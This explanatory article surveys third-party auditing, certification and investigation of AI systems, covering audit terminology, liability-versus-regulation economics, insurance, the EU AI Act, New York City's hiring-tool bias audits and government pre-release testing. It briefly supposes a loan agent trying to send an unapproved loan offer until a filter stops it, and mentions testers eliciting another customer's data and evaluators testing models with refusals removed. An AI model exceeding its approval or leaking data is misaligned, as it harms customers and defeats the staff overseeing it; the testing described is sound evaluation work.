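# Third-Party Audit and Certification of AI Systems: Before Deployment, During Use and After Failure

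## Audits, certificates and investigations: the terms and the dispute

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body checks an AI system, or the company behind it, and reports the findings. The third party neither makes nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. Audits may take place before deployment (before a developer or an adopting organisation makes the system available for real use), at intervals while people are using the system, or after something has gone wrong.

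Governments and AI companies both took up the idea in 2026. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold). Their leaders were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, collects other proposals, ranging from audits of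 particular uses to a government office that approves systems before release.

People who agree that AI needs audits often mean different things by "audit." Bogen (2025) warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that legislators who leave the term vague may pass a law that appears to create accountability but changes nothing.

### The words, applied to one loan agent

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle loan enquiries. A software vendor builds the agent on a frontier developer's model. The agent answers customers' questions, quotes interest rates, collects income details and passes applications to human staff, who decide whether to lend.

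An **evaluation** is a test of what a model or system does. A laboratory might send the loan agent 5,000 scripted enquiries and find that it quotes the wrong rate 12 times. That number alone does not show whether the agent is good enough.

An **audit** is a systematic check of a system or organisation against stated requirements, ending in a report. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the standard terms that testers and certifiers use. Under its definition, the requirements must exist before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect. If the bank's limit is one wrong quote per 1,000 enquiries, then 12 in 5,000 is a fail. An audit need not include an evaluation, because an auditor could spend the whole time reading complaint records and interviewing loan staff.

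**Certification** is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC reserve the word for third parties and call a maker's own statement a "declaration". Under their definitions, certification carries no legal guarantee of its own, covers only its stated scope, and can be suspended or withdrawn by the issuer. For example, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, shows the bank that the vendor's management system conforms to the standard. It does not measure how often the loan agent misquotes a rate.

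**Accreditation** is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. An accreditation body would examine the firm that certifies the loan agent, but would not need to examine the agent itself.

In product law, **conformity assessment** is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the maker may carry it out alone or may need a third party. In the European Union, that third party is a **notified body**, a certifier that a member state designates to do this. California's counterpart is the **independent verification organization** (IVO), an AI auditor that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks.

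An **investigation** starts from an event, such as the agent telling a customer that a loan's interest rate is 4.9 per cent when it is actually 9.4. An investigator asks which version of the model was running, which rate sheet the agent had retrieved and whether anyone at the bank had seen a warning. The investigator may find that everyone followed every rule.

### Who checks, who pays and who relies on the result

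The vendor's own testing of the loan agent is a first-party check. If the bank tests the agent before signing the contract, that is a second-party check, because the bank has an interest as a user. A third-party check is done by someone who neither supplies the agent nor has a user's interest in it. Control matters more than employment, so under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who runs the vendor's internal audit on its behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check.

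Standards differ on where regulators fit in this scheme. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as representatives of users, which would make their checks second-party, but ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. AI researchers Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define third parties loosely in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, as any people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same bank might qualify.

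*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) treats independence as a matter of degree, which may be the better view. An outsider with no contract can publish anything but may never see the loan agent's logs, while a contracted auditor sees them but may have to accept limits on what to publish.

Accountants have worked out the parties in more detail. Their international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts is IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, usually known as ISAE 3000. (IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.) In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in a claim. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI auditors should adopt this structure and stop inventing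 their own. Brown runs an AI audit firm, so this is an interested view, but the structure is useful whoever recommends it. It has five roles:

- The responsible party is the one under scrutiny. For the loan agent this is the bank, which answers for how the agent treats customers. If the engagement covered only the agent's design, it would be the vendor.
- The measurer or evaluator compares the agent with the criteria. This could be the laboratory with its 5,000 enquiries, or the bank's own risk staff.
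- The engaging party commissions the work and normally pays for it.
- The practitioner is the audit firm that weighs the evidence and signs the conclusion.
- The intended users rely on that conclusion. They might be the bank's directors, its supervisor or its customers.

One organisation can hold several roles, so the bank could be the responsible party, engaging party and intended user at once. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in either case. Paying for its own audit therefore does not make the audit a first-party check, but it does give the auditor a reason to keep the bank happy.

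Setting the criteria falls outside the five roles; a legislature, a standards body or the bank itself might do it. Brown distinguishes established criteria, which recognised bodies issue, from criteria developed for a single engagement, and reports that most AI audits today depend on the second kind. Under ISAE 3000 the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The loan agent is fair" would not meet these requirements, but "The agent offers the same rate to applicants with the same income and credit history, in at least 99.9 per cent of paired enquiries" might. If nobody can supply suitable criteria, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law compels acceptance, in which case the practitioner may not present the report as following the standard.

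An auditor's conclusion can also give either reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion that the loan agent's error rate is below the ceiling. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that it found nothing to suggest the rate is above the ceiling. A customer who sees "audited" on the bank's website cannot tell which level of assurance the bank bought.

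### Timing and role are separate

An auditor in the **governance role** checks that safeguards exist and work, so that someone can permit, limit or correct the system's use. An investigator in the **forensic role** reconstructs a particular failure to establish what happened, why, and who or what was responsible. The loan agent could require either role at any stage, before or after a failure.

| | Governance role | Forensic role |
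|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | An auditor checks the agent's quotes and staff controls before customers can use it. | In a trial with invented applicants, the agent tries to send a loan offer that no employee has approved, and a filter stops it. An investigator reconstructs the near miss. |
| **During use** | The auditor repeats the check every six months and after each change of model. | The bank corrects one wrong quote before the customer signs. An investigator traces its cause while the agent keeps running. |
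| **After failure** | The bank has switched the agent off. An auditor checks the repaired safeguards before it goes back into service. | The agent has misquoted rates to 400 borrowers. An investigator establishes how, and whether the bank, the vendor or the model's developer was responsible. |

Near-miss investigations are the easiest to forget. Even if nobody lost money and the product had not launched, the investigator still has to preserve the logs, reconstruct the sequence of events and explain it, as after a disaster. A governance check after a failure is also easy to mislabel as an investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists serious incidents, alongside new model releases, among the events that should trigger a new review. The auditor who does that review checks whether the controls work now, and somebody else can work out who was to blame.

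Ordinary audits also cover past events. An auditor who samples last quarter's loan conversations to check whether staff reviewed the ones they should have is not investigating a failure. The IAASB excludes testimony in legal proceedings from assurance engagements, so an accountant who gives evidence in a lawsuit over the 400 borrowers is not providing assurance, even if the documents are the same.

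### What people mean by "audit"

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University call their method "assurance" rather than "audit" to avoid the "retrospective, punitive, and compliance-triggered" associations of auditing. They use "audit" to mean an examination of a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance covers the process of building the system as well as its outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement.

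In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues used "audit" to include almost everything that Kim and colleagues exclude from the term. They define a frontier AI audit as a third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. It covers governance as well as models, during both development and deployment. They also grade audits by how much confidence each can support.

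The disagreement is mostly about what "audit" means, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use the word more broadly. The broader use fits the standards better. The ISO/IEC definition of an audit does not mention deployment or punishment. For accountants, as the title of ISAE 3000 implies, an audit of financial accounts is one kind of assurance engagement, which differs from the others in what it examines, not in when it takes place.

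Laws add narrower meanings. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor measures a specified bias metric. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, requires outside auditors to confirm that frontier developers comply with their own safety frameworks. Passing either audit does not imply passing the other. For example, a developer could follow its safety framework fully and still sell a biased hiring tool.

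### Can a check prevent a failure?

One side of the dispute, argued most clearly by Brundage and colleagues, holds that independent checks can prevent failures. They point out that a developer judges whether a system is safe while under pressure to release it quickly, and that an outsider is free of that pressure. They expect a company to invest in safeguards earlier if it knows a review is coming. They also cite a short record of government institutes in Britain and the United States testing models before deployment and finding safety problems, which the developers addressed before release. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in time to fix them, though it is harder to know how much harm the faults would have done. They add that serious oversight of cars, aviation and food often began only after major disasters, and they want oversight of AI to begin before one. Several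 of them work for organisations that test AI models or certify products and that would gain business from the proposed audits.

The other side holds that without settled standards or a record of failures to learn from, independent checks are mainly useful after incidents. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified against the Illinois bill for NetChoice, a technology trade association, and called the bill's audit duty an impossible obligation. NetChoice (2026) objected that there are no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods for frontier models, while companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice shares the view that settled standards are missing, but it was trying to defeat a mandate, not arguing for audits after incidents instead.

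The full position seems to have no named owner. Put together as an argument, it would run like this:

1. An audit compares a system with requirements that someone fixed beforehand.
2. To choose requirements that prevent harm, people need to know how such systems fail, and they learn that largely from failures.
3. AI has few settled standards and a short record of failures, and the systems change quickly.
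4. So an auditor who checks an AI system before any failure will measure what is easy to measure, or apply home-made criteria, and a pass will give false confidence.
5. After an incident there is a definite event with evidence to examine. An investigator can explain it without any prior standard, and the explanation helps people write one.

Some people who do not share the conclusion support the third step. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems that are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brown, who wants more auditing, reports on the audits of very large online platforms required by the EU's Digital Services Act. Audit firms could check whether a platform had followed its procedures, but they found hardly any criteria for the behaviour of its algorithms, so each firm made up its own. These audits support the complaint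 about standards, but they also show that auditors can do a good deal of work without them.

Illinois avoids the problem by having auditors check each developer against its own framework. This makes an audit possible, but Brundage and colleagues concede that confirming a company's claims is worth little if the claims are trivial. They want auditors to apply outside standards and informal best practice as well, which again raises the question of who decides what best practice is.

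The fourth step is weaker. It counts much more against audits and certificates, which need criteria, than against evaluations, which do not. Bogen describes exploratory testing, in which testers probe a system for harms that nobody has listed in advance. A tester who gets the loan agent to reveal another customer's income has found something worth fixing without needing a standard. Failure records do not have to come from harmed customers either, since near misses in a trial supply some of them. Tests before release miss harms that appear only in real use, as Bogen also notes, but an audit that begins after deployment comes too late to shape the original design.

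The sceptical argument is strongest against the certificate, which requires someone to conclude that the agent is safe enough because the testers found certain faults and the vendor fixed them. People will later rely on that conclusion. Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in the fact that a favourable audit could help clear a responsible company in court. CDT warns that a badly designed system of third-party checks could protect AI companies more than it protects people. If the vendor wrote the criteria behind the loan agent's certificate, the certificate may protect the bank but not the 400 borrowers.

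## Why it matters whether a check comes before or after harm

The prospect of a check after a failure can help prevent the failure. If a company expects investigators to trace a disaster to its product and a court to make it pay, it has a reason to buy safeguards beforehand. If this legal duty to pay, called liability, worked perfectly, nobody would need to audit a system before release, because the company would already be taking every precaution worth its cost. The case for early checks therefore depends on where liability fails to give companies enough reason to take precautions.

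The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a journal published in 1984, compared liability with regulation, meaning safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Four factors decide between them:

- **Knowledge.** A company usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. If the regulator knows more about the danger, regulation does better.
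- **Ability to pay.** A company cannot lose more than it has. If the harm could exceed its assets, the threat of paying is too weak, which favours regulation.
- **Chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not know that anyone harmed them, or who did. This also favours regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money only after harm, while inspections cost money every year. This usually favours liability.

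A compulsory audit before release is a form of regulation. Someone has to pay for it even if nothing would have gone wrong, but it works even if the company is insolvent or victims don't sue.

### A $5 million safeguard

Suppose an AI system's failure would cost $1 billion, and the firm behind the system has $100 million. The chance of failure is 1 per cent. A $5 million safeguard would cut it to 0.2 per cent.

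The safeguard is worth buying for society because it costs $5 million and reduces expected harm by $8 million, from $10 million to $2 million. But the firm can lose at most $100 million, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $0.8 million, from $1 million to $0.2 million. A firm that cares only about money will not spend $5 million to save $0.8 million, even if it is certain that a court would find against it.

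The answer changes with the firm's assets and with the chance that victims sue:

| Firm's assets | Expected liability saved if victims always sue | Expected liability saved if victims sue half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| $625 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $1 billion or more | $8 million | $4 million |

A firm with more than $625 million will buy the safeguard without a regulator requiring it if victims always sue, but no firm will if victims sue only half the time.

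Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this in general form. The firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make the following total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance of a lawsuit, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. Society would want the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two totals match only if victims always sue and the firm can pay in full.

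Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If victims of a $1 billion harm sue only half the time, doubling the damages to $2 billion restores the firm's incentive to prevent the harm, provided the firm can pay. A firm with $100 million can't pay even the original damages, so doubling them doesn't change its incentive. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages for AI harms too large for any company or insurer to cover. Courts could not collect these damages after such a catastrophe, so they would have to award them earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents that the company can still afford.

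### Why governments use both

A regulator could order every firm to buy the safeguard, but this would waste money at firms whose systems could do less harm. If a system could do only $100 million of harm, the same $5 million would avoid just $0.8 million of expected harm, wasting $4.2 million. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell low-risk firms from riskier ones, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk firms then spend too much and high-risk firms too little. Under liability, each firm responds to its own risk, but too weakly.

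Combining regulation before harm with liability after it usually works best. The regulator sets a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier firms to exceed it. Shavell found two exceptions. If firms can always pay damages and victims always sue, liability alone is enough. If the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm do more than the rule requires, adding liability gains nothing.

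Many lawsuits depend on negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that negligence alone gives poor results under uncertainty and that a safety standard can correct them. They also concluded that the standard should be lower than it would be without negligence liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, added a premise missing from the argument.

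NetChoice has argued against audits on the grounds that AI has no settled standards. The same complaint applies to negligence suits, because a judge deciding whether a developer was careful enough also needs a standard to compare the developer with, and waiting until after a disaster does not provide one.

Early standards can also encourage useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that if complying with a standard protects a firm from some lawsuits, the firm may go ahead with an innovation that the risk of being sued would otherwise have deterred.

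### What people learn by waiting

Shavell's factors assume that knowledge is fixed, but people learn about a technology by using it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge gave the example of the car, which governments could have reshaped easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee leaded petrol and smog.

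The dilemma partly supports the sceptics, since early rules for AI rest partly on guesses. But it is also a reason not to wait. Once the bank has closed the call centre that used to answer loan enquiries, it cannot switch off its loan agent without turning borrowers away, even if an investigator finds a fault in the agent.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. The bank could start with 500 customers and keep the call centre open for a year. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some ability to predict the harm. Croy also points out that complete ignorance is rare. People could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of the first cars. The effects of a hiring tool are similarly foreseeable because, although the software is new, discrimination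 is a familiar problem. The effects of the most capable general-purpose models are harder to foresee, more like those of the car in 1908.

Checking early has drawbacks too. In the worked example, the safeguard leaves society $3 million better off. If the product is worth $1 million a week to its users, a check that delays release by more than three weeks costs more than the safeguard gains. A premature standard can also lock in the wrong safeguard, so that every firm spends $5 million on something that does not work.

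An audit that creates false confidence can be worse than no audit. Suppose an auditor approves a safeguard that doesn't work, and reassured customers use the system twice as much. The chance of failure rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and expected harm rises from $10 million to about $20 million. Even a correct audit can mislead if people rely on it for too long. Brundage and colleagues, who favour early audits, warn that changes to an AI system can make some findings misleading within days or weeks.

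### A biased hiring tool

One reason to favor liability for a hiring tool is that the vendor and the employer hold the applicants' data and know what the job requires. Another is that most employers could afford to compensate an applicant for one lost job offer.

An employer that uses a biased hiring tool may never be sued by most of the people it harms, which is a strong reason to check the tool before it is used. Each rejected applicant sees only one rejection, and the bias shows only across thousands of them. If the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people who lose $5,000 each, and one in 100 sues, the employer can expect to pay $50,000 for $5 million of harm. An early check also costs less to administer, because an auditor can compare selection rates for all applicants at once, while a court would need evidence about each person's loss.

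The argument for auditing a hiring tool depends much more on how hard the harm is to see than on how large it is. Because the harm builds up one applicant at a time, an audit in the first month of use may prevent nearly as much of it as an audit before release.

### A catastrophic failure of a frontier model

If a frontier model helped someone make and release a deadly pathogen, differences in knowledge could favour either liability or regulation. The developer knows the AI model best, which favours liability. But Shavell extended his analysis to dangers that a regulator understands and firms underestimate, where regulation can correct the firms' mistake. A government may well know more than an AI company about how people build biological weapons.

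AI developers may be unable to pay for the harm their systems cause, which is a strong reason to check those systems before harm occurs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it would depend on whether investors put in more money. Those finances date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown since. But a pathogen could do far more than $20 billion of damage. If it killed a million people, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion, about nine times the $1.1 trillion that Trout gives as the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers.

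Trout at first expected the main problem to be that developers could not pay for the harm they cause, but came to doubt this. Making OpenAI or xAI hold $20 billion in cash would probably not change how their chief executives behave. Trout thinks competition for customers matters more. Frequent errors lose sales, so developers have good reason to fix them, but preventing a rare disaster wins almost no sales. If this is right, even a developer that could pay for the disaster would do too little to prevent it.

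The chance that an AI company will escape being sued is also a reason to check systems before harm occurs, though a weaker one. Victims of a catastrophe would certainly look for someone to sue, but they might not identify the AI company. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

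Liability is nominally cheaper to administer, because audits cost money every year and a catastrophe may never come. But audits cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. If ten developers each spent $10 million a year on audits, the $100 million total would be worth spending if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000.

Three of the four factors thus give little reason to rely on lawsuits alone. But an auditor might still not find the fault in time, and the harder a disaster is to foresee, the harder it is to know what to test.

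### Insurance as a reason to check early

Insurance can turn a possible later payment into a cost the company faces now. Suppose the law requires the firm with $100 million, from the earlier example, to insure against the full $1 billion loss. If the chances of failure in that example are yearly, an insurer that charges only the expected loss would charge $10 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it. The firm would then save $8 million in premiums by spending $5 million on the safeguard, so it would buy the safeguard.

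This depends on the law requiring the cover. Otherwise the firm would not pay $10 million to insure against a loss it expects to cost it $1 million. It also depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the safeguard works, since an insurer that can't tell would charge the same price either way. Insurers therefore have a reason to send in auditors, as insurers of steam boilers did in the nineteenth century. Finally, the firm must have a liability to insure against. In 2025 a California working group's draft report on frontier models presented insurance as a useful policy tool. Comments on the draft report (2025), which appeared on the website of the Institute for Law & AI but do not represent its views, criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. The comments argue that insurance probably will not work without liability.

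Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would manage AI risks well, because they managed the risk of cyberattacks badly. Companies hid most attacks, so insurers had little data, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. They judged customers' security by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its defences often paid no less. Insurers that wanted stricter checks risked losing customers to rivals. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable to insurers, and credits their caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard.

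Trout's best counterexample is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what the inspectors find. It also has a monopoly on some of the cover that the law requires, so no rival can undercut it after it has paid to make a plant safer. Trout wants something similar for AI, in which a few large developers would have to buy cover, for catastrophes only, from one specialist insurer that they would ideally own together. Trout thinks a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million would mostly produce cheap policies and weak checks. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the comparison is fair. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies to inspect, though its products change much faster than reactors do.

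By November 2026, however, insurers were increasingly excluding AI losses from general liability and professional policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to the state.

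When an insurer excludes a harm from coverage, a company that can pay for that harm has more reason to be careful, because it must now pay alone. But a company with only $100 million can still lose no more than that, however much harm it causes, and no insurer has a reason to inspect it.

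## Approval and certification before deployment

When neither lawsuits nor insurers give a company enough reason to check its product, a legislature can make the check a condition of sale. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the most detailed procedure of this kind for AI. A company must show that a "high-risk" system meets legal requirements before selling it. For most of these systems, the company that makes the system does the checking itself.

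### From classification to declaration

Suppose the vendor of the loan agent wants to sell it in the EU. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider does nearly all the work before sale.

The vendor first checks whether the Act classifies the agent as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, policing and judging whether someone is creditworthy. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, lift or toy, and that law requires a third-party assessment. Because the bank's staff make the lending decision, the vendor could reasonably conclude that the loan agent falls outside both lists. If the vendor added a score predicting whether each applicant would repay, the agent would be used to judge creditworthiness and would be high-risk.

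The vendor makes this decision alone. It may even treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. A vendor that uses this exemption must still write down its reasoning before sale and register the system, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form in July 2026. The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software that only makes a lift run more efficiently.

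If the agent is high-risk, the vendor must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, build in logging and human oversight, and make it suitably accurate and secure. These requirements are broad; the Act sets no maximum number of wrong quotes, for instance. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. A vendor that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't follow them must show by other means that it complies.

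The vendor then writes a technical file describing what the agent is for, how it works, what data went into it, how the vendor tested it, how staff can overrule it and which later changes are already planned. The file would include the laboratory's finding of 12 wrong quotes in 5,000 enquiries.

The vendor then carries out the conformity assessment itself, following the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the technical file to check that the agent does too. It also confirms that the file matches its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale. No outsider reads the file unless an authority asks for it.

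Finally, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the agent in an EU database. The declaration makes the vendor legally responsible for the claim, but it is not a certificate because no third party has confirmed anything.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies, or a change in the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes are exempt if the provider specified them in advance in the technical file. This matters for a loan agent, whose vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. If the vendor planned for the new model and it stays within the limits in the file, the vendor can argue that the change is not substantial. If the new model starts weighing applicants' postcodes,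 the change probably is substantial. It is also hard to tell whether a change is substantial when a bank adapts the agent itself. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of research on AI audits, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) note that the Act leaves it unclear how much a company can alter someone else's AI before it takes on legal duties of its own.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

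The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the governing provision, shows that not every high-risk system needs an outside assessor, although press reports often suggest otherwise. The table gives the provision's rules, with the dates from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
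| Biometrics, such as recognising faces in a crowd | The provider may do it alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise a notified body must. | 2 December 2027 |
| The other Annex III uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
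| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software in Europe for ranking job applicants does its own assessment of the software, as does a vendor of credit scores. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these uses, but under Article 43 it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments.

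Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment by a notified body if it has followed all the relevant harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option when the product contains high-risk AI. Under Article 43, however, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for AI.

When a notified body takes part under the Act's own procedure, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical file, and it can run its own tests. If police or immigration officers will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for any required third-party assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises, including many that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

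The dates in the table are later than those in the original Act, which would have applied the rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. White & Case reported in July 2026 that many of the technical standards and guidelines were still in development.

To ease the shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets a certifier apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. It also lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess high-risk AI, under conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This will help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but the permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect. Once those rules apply, certifiers will need full designation.

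If standards are late and a provider of a biometric system has none to follow, it cannot assess its own system and must go to a notified body. European law therefore requires more outside checking when standards are missing, although NetChoice treated their absence as a reason for less. The notified body would have to decide how accurate a facial recognition system must be without an agreed benchmark.

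### New York City's bias audit

New York City has enforced a narrower rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main measure is the **impact ratio**. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people the tool selected by the number who applied, which gives a selection rate. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs through one tool:

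| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 500 | 185 | 37% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 500 | 145 | 29% | 0.73 |

An auditor who compared only men with women would find selection rates of 38.5 and 33.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.87. Comparing only white with Black applicants would give a ratio of 0.85. Both look acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", an American rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. The city's rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race, and these show that the tool selects Black women at less than three-quarters of the rate for white men.

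Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The employer could publish the 0.73 ratio and keep using the tool, although it might lose a discrimination suit under other laws. The required ratios do not cover age or disability, and they do not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every group.

An audit before first use is also difficult because the employer has no results of its own to audit. The city's rules let the auditor use other employers' data or, if there isn't enough, test data. But a tool that treats applicants evenly at a hospital chain might not do so at a law firm.

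Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can conclude that its managers have the last word and publish nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is evading the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. This may mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

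The city did little to check whether companies were complying. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which were a poor way to find violations because rejected applicants can seldom detect bias themselves. It had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

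### Governments that test models themselves

The EU's conformity assessment applies to systems with particular uses, and Local Law 144 applies to hiring and promotion tools. Neither requires an assessor to approve a frontier model before its release. The American and British governments test such models themselves, with the developers' agreement.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models before deployment. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write malware during a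 test, evaluators learn little about how well it could do so for someone who got past the refusal. However, testing this version measures the danger without showing how well the safeguards on the released product contain it.

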